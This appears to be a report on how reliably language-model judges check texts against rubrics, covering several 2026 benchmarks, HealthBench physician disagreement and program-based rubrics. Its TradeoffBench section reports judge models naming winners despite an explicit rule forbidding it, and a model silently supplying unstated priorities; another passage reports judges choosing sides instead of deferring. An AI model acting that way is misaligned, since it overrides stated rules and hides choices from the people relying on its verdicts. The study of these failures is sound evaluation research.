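Before building the benchmark, the researchers tried this procedure on 506 items that people had labelled. When the four models agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. On disputed items, a majority vote was right 69.5% of the time and o3 alone was right 79.9% of the time. When o3 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed on a disputed item, they were right 85.4% of the time. Two people later labelled a random sample of 160 items from the finished benchmark and matched its labels 85% of the time.

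The researchers started with 20,685 criteria and kept about one in six. The four models had at first disagreed even on the easy items, so scores on this benchmark are lower than a user should expect on an ordinary checklist.

### Scores on the easy and hard parts

The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Easy part | Hard part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2% | – |
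| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 73.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |
| o3 | – | 84.8% |

The selection of hard items puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage. The four original models disagreed on every hard item, so at least one was wrong each time, and their average accuracy on the hard part could not have exceeded 75% in that round. GPT-4o was not used in the selection, so its 56% is better evidence of a weak judge.

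The bias instead favors o3, because o3 helped to set the labels. Its lead of less than two points over Gemini 3 Pro therefore means little. DeepSeek-R1 also helped to set the labels but scored only 73.6% when it judged the items without the other models' reasons.

Errors in the labels also limit the scores. If 15% of the labels are wrong, a judge that always agreed with people would score about 85%. Gemini 3 Pro and o3 already score close to that, so the benchmark can't show whether a newer judge is better than they are.

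### Human labels for long texts

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) presents RuVerBench, a benchmark that uses only human labels. It contains 1,615 criteria for research reports written by AI systems and 843 for logs of every command and edit made by coding agents. Two groups of people labelled all 2,458 items independently and agreed on 90.4%, and Peng, Qi and colleagues settled the rest. The researchers had already removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check, such as a demand for the most up-to-date information without a date.

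On the research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average balanced accuracy of 94.7%, while the two groups of annotators averaged 94.5% against the final labels. On the coding logs, GPT-5.4 was the best judge at 89.4%, and the annotators averaged 90.5%. The comparison slightly favors the annotators, because the final labels were based on their own labels. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, reached 88.1% on the reports but only 71.6% on the logs, which are about seven times as long.

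These scores are much higher than those on the hard part of *RubricEval*, partly because the judges are newer and partly because Peng and colleagues did not select criteria that judges disagreed on. But even a judge that is right about each criterion 95% of the time would get every verdict on a ten-item checklist right only about 60% of the time, if its errors are independent.

The judges made two main kinds of error. The first was accepting partial evidence. One criterion required all the information in a report to date from 2019 to 2023, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed a report that stated that period but also used older evidence. The second was adding requirements to the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described the filters GitHub offers for code matching public sources, because the report did not call the filters a necessary safeguard.

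Stricter prompts did not reliably help. An instruction to pass only explicit and complete matches raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on the coding logs by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps only with some errors. If a judge is right about a criterion with probability p on each run, the majority of three runs is right with probability

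p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each run independently has a 0.8 chance of being right, a majority vote of three runs has a 0.90 chance. If each run has only a 0.3 chance, the vote's chance falls to 0.22, so voting makes errors more likely on verdicts the judge usually gets wrong. On the coding logs, voting over five runs raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 4.3 points, while voting over nine runs lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 3.6. On the research reports, voting made little difference.

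### Jev and the language models of autumn 2026

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested newer models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, including Jev, the commercial model that had mostly beaten RubriX on human labels. They call Jev a decision model because it returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They compared Jev and a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, released in October 2026, with the cheaper models from three large developers.

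Two of the nine test sets contain only yes-or-no criteria. One has 819 verdicts on chemistry students' answers, labelled by teaching assistants, and the other has 406 verdicts on medical chatbot replies, labelled by physicians. In the table, "wrong pass" is the share of unmet criteria that the judge passed, and "wrong fail" is the share of met criteria that it failed.

| Judge | Chemistry: accuracy | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Medicine: accuracy | Wrong passes | Wrong fails |
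|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0% | 32.2% | 10.1% | 77.1% | 31.4% | 15.6% |
| Decider | 80.3% | 28.6% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 38.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 30.1% | 16.8% | 70.4% | 17.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 21.1% | 25.9% | 79.6% | 22.3% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 30.4% | 14.2% | 76.4% | 23.9% | 23.4% |

Even these recent judges' verdicts differed from the label on 19% to 30% of the criteria, though some of that may reflect disagreement among the experts. A judge can also be lenient with one rubric and harsh with another. GPT-5.6 Luna wrongly passed 30% of the unmet chemistry criteria, but on the medical replies it wrongly failed 40% of the criteria that the physicians considered met. The owner therefore can't assume that a judge known for strictness will be strict with her rubric.

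Jev's main advantage is its price. All 5,003 verdicts in the study cost about 6 cents with Jev, $1.84 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $20.59 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. At those rates, checking 400 product descriptions against five criteria would cost about 3 cents with Jev and $8 with Gemini. For a small shop, Gemini's written reasons are probably worth the difference.

Rao and Callison-Burch combined the two kinds of judge by letting Jev decide the clear cases and sending the doubtful ones to a language model. This saved money but gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge when they used the cheaper language models, because the judges were often wrong about the same texts. On criteria with graded levels, the language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

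In the study by Peng and colleagues, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped much more than chance would predict, although the figures seem low at 16% on the research reports and 21% on the coding logs. Errors were rare in that study, and if two judges each got 8% of verdicts wrong independently, they would share only about 4% of the errors that either of them made. A panel of these judges would therefore correct fewer mistakes than the low overlap suggests.

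### When the human label departs from the criterion

Some of the judges' apparent errors in Rao and Callison-Burch's study arose because the human raters did not apply the criterion as written. One criterion asks whether a chatbot's reply makes good use of a fact it was given. In 18 cases the chatbot was given no fact, yet the human raters passed all 18 replies. Jev marked 16 of them as failing, and each language model marked 12 or 13 as failing. Those failing verdicts are correct if the criterion is read literally, but they count as mistakes because they disagree with the human labels.

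Under another criterion, a reply passes if it is understandable, even if it is otherwise badly formed. The raters nevertheless failed replies that contradicted themselves. No judge failed more than eight of the 23 replies that the raters failed on this criterion. In a test with graded levels, two of three raters called an answer "entirely accurate" although it included the claim that an SD card needs no power supply. Jev and all three language models gave it a lower score.

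People may also share a standard that the rubric leaves out. Trained raters had scored essays by school students who were learning English, and the judges received the level descriptions but not that training. Jev's scores matched the raters' exactly only 13% of the time, and the mismatched scores were nearly always too low. Adding one level to every score would have raised the match to 50%, about as often as the raters matched each other. The Decider came close to the raters without any adjustment, and Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain why. They inferred these unwritten standards from the judges' errors, and they warn that their account needs an experiment to confirm it.

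The owner can prevent some of these conflicts by writing down her exceptions. If her staff pass a tent description that gives no battery life, she should state in the criterion that it applies only to products with a battery. Otherwise, a judge that follows the criterion as written will appear less accurate than one that infers what the staff meant.

### One criterion per call, or the whole list

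*RubricEval* tested two ways of sending criteria to a judge, each with and without written reasons before the verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy on a mix of easy and hard items.

| Judge and method | Verdict only | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, whole list in one call | 63.4% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1, one criterion per call | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, whole list in one call | 61.0% | 69.9% |
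| Qwen2.5-32B, one criterion per call | 69.0% | 77.4% |

RubricEval probably overstates the gain from separate calls. GPT-4.1 helped label the easy items using separate calls with reasons, so its score of 95.7% on them with the same method partly measures agreement with itself. On the hard items, which o3 and DeepSeek-R1 labeled, separate calls raised GPT-4.1's score by only about four points and Qwen's by five when both models gave reasons. Writing reasons first raised their scores on those items by seven and twelve points, respectively, so it is the better-supported choice.

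The method also affects how much judges differ. GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 judged the same model's responses on another benchmark. The share of criteria they passed ranged from 55% to 80% when they judged the whole list at once without giving reasons, and from 62% to 74% when they judged each criterion in a separate call and gave reasons.

Peng and colleagues' human labels suggest that the effect of judging several criteria in one call depends on the length of the text. On the research reports, putting two to four criteria into one call changed six judges' scores by −6.5 to +2.3 points. On the much longer coding logs, four or five criteria per call lowered every judge's score, often by more than 15 points. The test used only a fifth of the benchmark, with about 29 failures among the coding items, so changing the verdict on one of those failures could move a score by nearly two points,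 but the losses on the coding logs are too large and consistent for that to explain them.

Rao and Callison-Burch's texts were mostly short. Judging the whole rubric at once cut the language models' costs by roughly 18% to 45% and barely changed their accuracy relative to Jev's. A single call to a current model may therefore be good enough for an 80-word description and a handful of criteria. The owner can check by running both methods on descriptions she has already labelled.

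### Making the judge cite evidence

Written reasons help more if someone can check them. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RULERS. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist, which stays the same for every text. The judge marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and must cite evidence from the text. A program then checks whether the evidence follows that item's rules, for example by matching it to the text.

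RULERS then adds up the marks for each quality:

share of marks earned = sum of marks / (2 × number of items)

If the lantern description earns 2, 1 and 2 on three items about practical information, it has 5/6 of the possible points. On a scale from 1 to 5 that becomes 1 + 4 × 5/6, or about 4.3, which RULERS rounds to 4. In the last step, a formula fitted to 200 texts with human scores adjusts the results to match how people use the scale.

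On a set of student essays, RULERS with GPT-4o reached an agreement of 0.71 with human scores, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large errors more heavily. With the same model, CheckEval reached 0.45, and asking for a single score reached 0.44. RULERS had the advantage of using 200 human scores that the other two methods did not use in this comparison, although Hong and colleagues report that the final adjustment alone does not explain its lead. When Llama 3.1 8B judged summaries, CheckEval did better than RULERS, reaching 0.26 compared with 0.21.

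A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the text, but not that it supports the verdict. The words "Runs for 40 hours" may appear in the lantern description even if the claim is false. When a judge answers "no" because something is missing, the owner could ask it to list the passages that came closest to meeting the criterion, so that she at least has something to check.

### Which criteria judges handle well

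Judges are most accurate when a criterion names something visible and the evidence is easy to find. On the research reports in RuVerBench, 15 of the 18 judges scored highest on format, which covers structure and presentation. GPT-5.4 reached 95.1% on format but 86.4% on logic, which includes chains of reasoning and implied conditions. On the coding logs, judges were commonly weak on criteria about tool use, scoring between 59% and 90%, because they have to compare many commands with their results.

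Most of the judges in *RubricEval* scored below their own average on format criteria, which seems to contradict this. But the researchers had already discarded every criterion on which four models agreed, and that removed most simple format checks. The judges also had trouble with criteria about roles, topic limits, general quality and task completion, which often lack a clear boundary between a pass and a fail. The differences between types were fairly small, though. GPT-OSS-120B was right 82% of the time on roles and 86% overall, so the choice of judge matters more than the type of criterion.

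Criteria with "all", "only" or "never" are risky in long texts because one exception decides the verdict. In one coding log, GPT-5.4 marked a criterion as met after seeing that some repetitive tests followed the required pattern, although others did not. A judge is more likely to be right about "gives the price" than about "every technical term has an explanation", even if both seem equally clear to the user who stated them.

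The wording of a criterion also affects accuracy. One chemistry criterion read "any additional energy becomes kinetic energy", without specifying what to check. When Rao and Callison-Burch added a standard instruction to decide whether the answer contained what the criterion described, Jev's accuracy on it rose by 43 points. The same instruction lowered Jev's accuracy by 31 points on a medical criterion that required a reply to contain no harmful inaccuracies, perhaps because a "yes" there means that something is absent. That result rests on at most 13 verdicts, but it takes little effort to make the meaning of a "yes" explicit. The owner can write "Pass if the description contains no unexplained technical terms" instead of "No jargon".

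## TradeoffBench and rubrics that do not determine a winner

A judge can assess every criterion correctly and still have no basis for an overall verdict. Suppose one draft for the camping lantern explains every term but runs to 95 words, while another is short but leaves "IP67-rated" unexplained. If the shop owner hasn't decided how much brevity matters relative to explaining terms, her rubric does not determine which draft is better. A judge that picks one anyway has to supply that priority itself.

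*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. The table shows two ways of weighting the four criteria, both of which the rubric permits.

| Criterion | Met by | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
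| Names two travel options | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |

With the first weighting, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the second, B wins by the same margin.

### When a rubric supports a verdict

To compare two answers, let x be +1 for each criterion that only A meets, −1 for each that only B meets, and 0 where they are level. The weights w add up to 1:

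difference = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each permitted weighting gives one difference, and these differences form an interval. In the travel example it runs from −0.40 to +0.40, so either answer could win. The rubric supports a verdict only if every permitted weighting favours the same answer, which means the whole interval must be above zero for A or below zero for B. Pan and colleagues use "silent value completion" to mean naming a winner without such support and without stating the extra assumption behind the choice.

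Under the strict Pareto rule, which needs no weights, an answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on some criterion, neither wins. The verdicts are the same as if an answer had to come out ahead under every weighting that gives each criterion a positive weight.

With five criteria, comparing two answers has 3⁵ = 243 possible outcomes, and the Pareto rule gives a winner in only 62 of them. Conflicts are less common in practice. In HUMAINE, a large dataset in which people compared chatbots on four criteria and overall, the rule decides 78% of comparisons, probably because the better answer is often better on several criteria.

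### Judges that broke a stated rule

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether judges recognise conflicts. It uses simple tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion, with five criteria that a program can check: correctness, completeness, format, length and the use of a required word. In one pair, both answers correctly identify 66 as larger than 11. One includes all the required working but is too long, while the other is short but leaves out a required fact.

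In the main test, the judges received only a list showing whether answer A was better, answer B was better or the two were level on each unnamed criterion. They did not see the answers, which ruled out errors in scoring the criteria. The prompt included the full Pareto rule and an instruction not to use weights, priorities or majority voting.

Six open models with reasoning switched off were right on all 2,855 pairs with a clear winner or an exact tie. But on the 1,345 conflicts, where they should have answered "underdetermined", they named a winner between 9% (Mistral Small 24B) and 81% (GLM-4-9B) of the time.

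The researchers then swapped A and B. The six judges had named 2,233 winners in total, but only 577 stayed the same after the swap, and all 577 were better on more criteria than their rivals. The judges had therefore followed the forbidden majority rule in those cases, but because the criteria were unnamed, they had little else to base a consistent choice on. The other choices depended on the order of the answers. GLM-4-9B, for example, picked whichever answer came first in 766 of the pairs.

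Reasoning almost eliminated these errors. In another test, three models judged all 243 possible lists in several formats. With reasoning enabled, they broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts, compared with 2,075 without it. In one of those two errors, the model identified a four-to-one conflict but still chose the majority side.

### Unstated trade-offs

Reasoning helps a judge follow a stated rule, but it can't reveal a priority the user never gave. Pan and colleagues showed GPT-6.1-sol the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, for 400 judgments. With the Pareto rule in the prompt, the model never named a winner. Without the rule, it named one in 176 judgments, although it had reported a conflict each time and could have answered "underdetermined". In 119 of those 176 judgments (29.8% of all 400), it did not state the assumption behind its choice.

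The prompt allowed an explanation but did not include a request for that assumption, so a direct request might have produced it more often. The same model did better on real chat answers, where it gave a reason for the trade-off in 29 of the 36 judgments in which it reported a conflict and named a winner.

Its choices on the 400 judgments followed a clear pattern:

| Criteria on which each answer was better | Judgments | Share with a winner |
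|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 and 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 and 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 and 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 and 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 and 1 | 24 | 96% |

Whenever the judge model named a winner and one answer was ahead on more criteria, it chose that answer. It mostly behaved as if all criteria had equal weight, even though its input showed which criterion was correctness and which was format.

### The same rule with someone else's scores

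A judge can apply the right rule and still choose an answer the user would reject. Pan and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave an overall preference. The main test did not use a language model.

The researchers applied the Pareto rule to one rater's own criterion scores and compared the result with that rater's overall preference. They then replaced those scores with the average of the other three raters' scores and kept everything else the same. On the 2,707 comparisons that could be checked both ways, disagreement between the rule and the rater's preference rose from 16 cases (0.6%) to 780 (28.8%). Scores from a single other rater gave a similar result (29.9% on a slightly smaller set), so averaging did not cause the increase.

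The 0.6% figure is probably low because each rater gave both the criterion scores and the overall preference, and people tend to keep such answers consistent. The 28.8% figure reflects how much people differ over what counts as helpful or truthful. A language model judge also scores on someone else's behalf. In a smaller test with scores from GPT-6.1-sol, the rule contradicted the rater's preference in 56 of 153 decisions.

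New weights can't correct these errors, because a Pareto winner wins under any positive weights. If the judge rates a draft as plainer and the owner disagrees, she has to reword the criterion or change the judge.

### Whether common sense can fill the gap

Many users want a decision and expect a judge to handle small conflicts as a sensible colleague would. Simple defaults, such as weighting all criteria equally, often work. HUMAINE has 2,725 conflicts in which one answer was ahead on more criteria and the rater had an overall preference. Pan and colleagues' counts imply that equal weights matched the rater's preference in about 89% of them.

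Equal weights fail when one criterion matters much more than the others. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. With equal weights, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing beats "Paris" because it meets two criteria instead of one. In the paper's method, a language model compares the criteria two at a time and picks the one that matters more for the question. The method then calculates the weights that best fit these comparisons. If "more important" means three times the weight, correctness gets 0.6 and the other two criteria get 0.2 each, so the correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4. At twice the weight, the two answers would tie, so the result depends on which ratio someone chooses. The method predicted human preferences better than equal weights did on six benchmarks, which suggests that the models'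 comparisons are a useful guide to which criteria matter more.

But judge models weigh the same qualities differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate qualities. With two judges excluded for severe position bias, judges that chose different overall winners still agreed on 85.9% of the separate comparisons. The estimated influence of each quality on a judge's choices was stable for each judge but differed between judges. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

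Judges who chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time, so differing priorities do not explain every disagreement. People also differ in their priorities. In 21 cases chosen because models disagreed, seven people agreed on 93% of the separate comparisons but only 58% of the overall ones. A colleague's common sense might therefore differ from the owner's too.

A model's defaults can also change with an update. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models met requirements that the prompt left out. In 41% of cases the models met them almost every time. But after an update, performance was nearly twice as likely to drop sharply on unstated requirements as on stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim. These models are now old, and the study tested them as writers, not judges, but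 a judge's unstated priorities could change in the same way.

Common sense is good enough when the owner is choosing between two acceptable drafts. It is riskier when she applies one rubric to the whole catalogue, because a new model could change the priorities without her noticing.

### Weights, stated assumptions and deferral

The most direct remedy is for the user to state the weights, and a range is sometimes enough. On HUMAINE, Pan and colleagues let each of the four criteria count for 20% to 40%. The lowest possible difference is then

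0.2 × (sum of the x values + lowest x value)

If A is better on three criteria and worse on one, this gives 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 0.2, so A wins. If A is better on two, level on one and worse on one, the result is 0 and neither wins. These ranges raised the share of decided comparisons by 2.5 percentage points over the Pareto rule. The extra decisions contradicted the rater 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the Pareto decisions.

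Weights let a draft's strengths make up for its faults, which is wrong for some criteria. If an incorrect price should rule out a draft however well it reads, the owner needs a separate rule for rejecting it.

Users who can't put numbers on their priorities can instead pick the winner in a few pairs where their criteria conflict, but this method worked less well on MultiPref. Weights derived from up to four such choices per rater decided 110 more comparisons, and 16 of the 106 that could be checked were wrong. More labels help: Cao and colleagues fitted weights to 256 reference labels per dataset and raised the accuracy of four judges by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points.

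The owner can also ask the judge to state its assumption in a sentence, such as "I put plain language ahead of length", so that she can correct it. Like any stated reason, this may not be what decided the verdict, so she should check whether the judge makes the same trade-off in similar cases.

Deferral leaves the conflict for a person to settle. On HUMAINE, equal weights decided some comparisons that the 20%-to-40% ranges could not. These comparisons made up 8% of the equal-weight decisions but contained 54% of their errors, so checking them by hand is a good use of time.

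However, judges do not always defer when they should. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) let fact-checking judges call evidence "conflicting". On 150 claims labelled as conflicting in the dataset, a panel of three still chose a side 18.7% of the time, and four single judges did so 21% to 48% of the time. Some labels may be wrong, but two of the judges, when asked separately, recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had chosen a side. It is safer for the judge to score the criteria and a program to decide whether the scores support a winner, as Pan and colleagues also recommend.

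### ExecRubrics, a rubric written as a program

*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) replaces the judge with a Python program. A language model writes the program once from the rubric, and the program then scores every text. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had proposed a similar approach. A program can express rules that a list of weights cannot. For instance, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the program can reward safe alternatives and penalise recommending amoxicillin without a warning.

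The researchers had three models write three programs each and measured how often the programs preferred the better of two texts.

| Method | HealthBench (medical) | ArgQuality (arguments) | HelpSteer (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B applying the rubric | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| Nine programs, worst to best | 40–53% | 67–91% | 58–75% |

The best programs beat Qwen3-30B and came close to GPT-5.5 on two of the datasets. But a user would not know in advance which program was best, and on the medical conversations even the best did little better than guessing. The programs' main advantage is speed. The fastest took about 9 milliseconds per comparison, compared with 1.7 seconds for Qwen3-30B.

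The programs mostly check for particular words. One awards points for a well-reasoned argument if the text contains words such as "because" and "therefore" and is at least 40 words long, so a bad argument can score well. Dhole and colleagues acknowledge that writers could exploit such rules. Programs are better suited to some other tasks, such as labeling search results for relevance, which Agichtein (2026) tested in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* On three years of a standard test, the programs agreed with trained assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did.

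Anyone can read the trade-offs in an ExecRubrics program, but they may not be the user's. The researchers gave every criterion equal weight, and the model that wrote the code chose the keywords and points.

The shop owner could write only the final step as a program. A judge would decide whether each draft uses plain language, and code would check the price and the word count. Her program would then reject any draft with a wrong or missing price, prefer the plainer of two drafts that are both under 80 words, and send her any pair in which the plainer draft is too long. She would have to set these priorities herself, but they would stay the same if she switched to a new judge model.

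## HealthBench and how far experts agree on a single verdict

In HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, two physicians who applied the same criterion to the same chatbot answer reached opposite verdicts more than a fifth of the time. This limits what any test of a judge can show, because no judge can agree with both physicians when they disagree.

Each of its physician-written criteria carries points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, quote two of them. A response earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. A response's score is

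score = points for the criteria it meets / total positive points available

Physicians also graded responses, so that researchers could test model judges against them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgments, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 combinations of conversation, response and criterion. The judgments cover 34 general criteria that recur across conversations, not the thousands that were each written for one conversation. Nearly all the combinations (94.1%) have exactly two judgments.

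The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations. They passed 77% of responses overall, and two people who each passed 77% at random would disagree on about 35% of them. The physicians' kappa is therefore only about 0.36.

### What a macro-F1 of 0.71 means

GPT-4.1, now an old model, was HealthBench's original judge. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a medical benchmark that borrows HealthBench's scoring, gives its macro-F1 against the physicians as 0.709. F1 measures agreement on one kind of verdict, and macro-F1 is the mean of the two F1 values:

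F1 for "met" = 2 × (both say met) / (2 × (both say met) + disagreements)

F1 for "not met" = 2 × (both say not met) / (2 × (both say not met) + disagreements)

The rarer verdict counts as much as the common one, so a judge that passed everything would score only about 0.44 here.

If two physicians each pass 77% of cases and disagree on 22.5%, they both pass about 66% and both fail about 12%. F1 is then 0.85 for "met" and 0.51 for "not met", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.68. Agnoli and colleagues measured almost the same macro-F1 between physicians (0.681) in a sample of 3,000 labelled examples, and 0.707 for GPT-4.1.

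GPT-4.1 can have this small lead without being a better doctor. A judge that follows the typical physician avoids the unusual decisions any individual makes, so it can match a randomly chosen physician more often than another physician would.

Borgohain and Mariathas read the 0.709 mainly as a ceiling set by the physicians' disagreement, but the ceiling could be higher. A judge that matched both physicians whenever they agreed, and one of the two whenever they split, would reach about 0.84. No real judge could score that high, because some pairs of physicians agree by luck.

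Newer judges still do not score much higher. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, compared with 0.672 for the physicians. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) left out ties, which removes most of the cases where physicians disagreed. On the remaining cases, a majority vote of five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5, still reached only 0.681. This suggests that judge errors limit the score in addition to physician disagreement. However, these judges ran at low reasoning settings, and leaving out ties makes failures rarer, which makes a high macro-F1 harder to reach.

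### Where the physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model that splits each verdict into four parts:

verdict = overall average + physician + criterion + residual

Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, so few physicians are consistently lenient or strict. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria account for 15.8% of the variance, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. But the criterion explains only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagree, so criteria that are harder to meet are not necessarily more disputed.

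The remaining 81.8% is the residual, which includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences in quality that both physicians recognised, because the model has no term for the response. The split rate can roughly separate the two. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance between physicians on the same case is half the split rate, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 62% of it. Subtracting the 2.4% for lenient and strict physicians leaves about 60 percentage points of the residual for disagreement over particular cases, and about 22 for responses that were better or worse.

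Disagreement is highest on borderline answers. Physicians split on 38.5% of cases in the group with the lowest pass rates, but on only 1.9% of cases where nearly everyone passed the response. Part of this pattern is expected because the pass rates and the disagreements are calculated from the same verdicts. When Borgohain and Mariathas left each case out of its own quality measure, the pattern remained but explained only 3% of the variation.

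Missing information also matters. For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether the conversation left anything uncertain and, if so, what kind of uncertainty it was.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians split | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | – |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

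Physicians can apparently agree on how a response should handle a question that medicine hasn't settled. They disagree more when they don't know enough about the patient, such as when someone asks about a missed dose without naming the drug. The missing facts may not be the only cause, because conversations that lack context may also have more disputable criteria, such as whether the response asks for the right details. These categories explain just 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

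### How wrong verdicts change one response's score

Agnoli and colleagues found a median of 12 criteria per question in the part of HealthBench they used. Suppose that all 12 carry equal points and that each verdict has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The standard deviation of the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 12) ≈ 0.12

The errors also pull scores towards the middle. A response that meets 9 of the 12 criteria should score 0.75, but the judge will on average pass 9 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 7.8 of them, for a score of 0.65. Scores from 0.53 to 0.77 are within one standard deviation of that.

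When one response meets ten criteria and another meets eight, the worse one scores higher about one time in five, and the two tie about one time in six. A shop owner who uses checklist scores to choose between two drafts faces the same odds if her judge is this inaccurate.

Real errors are often not independent. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers with ten-item checklists. The model passed 10.4% of the items missing from the answers but failed only 0.1% of those present, and its errors clustered by question. If the errors on 12 criteria have a pairwise correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 0.12 to about 0.17.

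Averaging over many responses removes most of the random error, but not a consistent bias. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma-4-31B gave GPT-OSS-120B's answers an average of 59.9% on HealthBench, while Qwen3-30B-A3B gave the same answers 69.3%. OpenAI had reported 53.0% with GPT-4.1 as the judge, on a separate set of answers from the same model. A fixed correction would not make the judges agree, because Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for one conversation and stricter on the general ones.

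Physicians' scores for a single response also vary widely. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had two physicians check a response to each. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, but their scores for the same case differed by 0.235 on average. If the disagreements had been spread at random over 12 equally weighted criteria, the average difference would have been about 0.11. Part of the excess comes from the criteria's unequal points, since disagreement over one 10-point criterion can change a score substantially. The rest probably comes from disagreements that cluster in the same cases.

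The researchers then settled the disputed verdicts and tested nine judge set-ups against the result. Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a macro-F1 of 0.85, but their case scores were off by an average of 0.144 and 0.187 respectively. Judges that are equally accurate on single criteria can therefore differ in how accurately they score a whole response.

### Whether clearer criteria help

Some HealthBench criteria need repair. Hisada and colleagues found some that contradicted each other, apparently because several physicians had written parts of the same rubric. In one case, a breastfeeding woman on an antidepressant asks how to feel less groggy. A response could earn 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose, and lose 10 for the same advice if it didn't tell her to consult her psychiatrist first. Under another criterion, a response would lose 8 points for telling a caller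 what to do when an ambulance arrives, even though this is good advice.

Negative wording can also reverse a verdict. In Han and Kim's preliminary checks, one criterion was met only if the response asked no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response consisting of such questions failed, but then marked the criterion as met.

Experiments on clearer wording have had mixed results. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested two older judges on student essays and on how well responses followed instructions. For one set of essays, adding examples and context raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores for the essays' ideas from 0.474 to 0.552, while Llama 3.1 70B's correlation stayed at 0.552. More complex rubrics tended to lower agreement with people.

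Those researchers had human scores to check the edits against. Han and Kim tested a cheaper method that needs none until the final evaluation:

1. A model splits the rubric into clauses.
2. Five judges apply each clause to a set of texts.
3. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrites the clauses on which the judges disagree most, and adds examples if the judges agreed unanimously on suitable ones.

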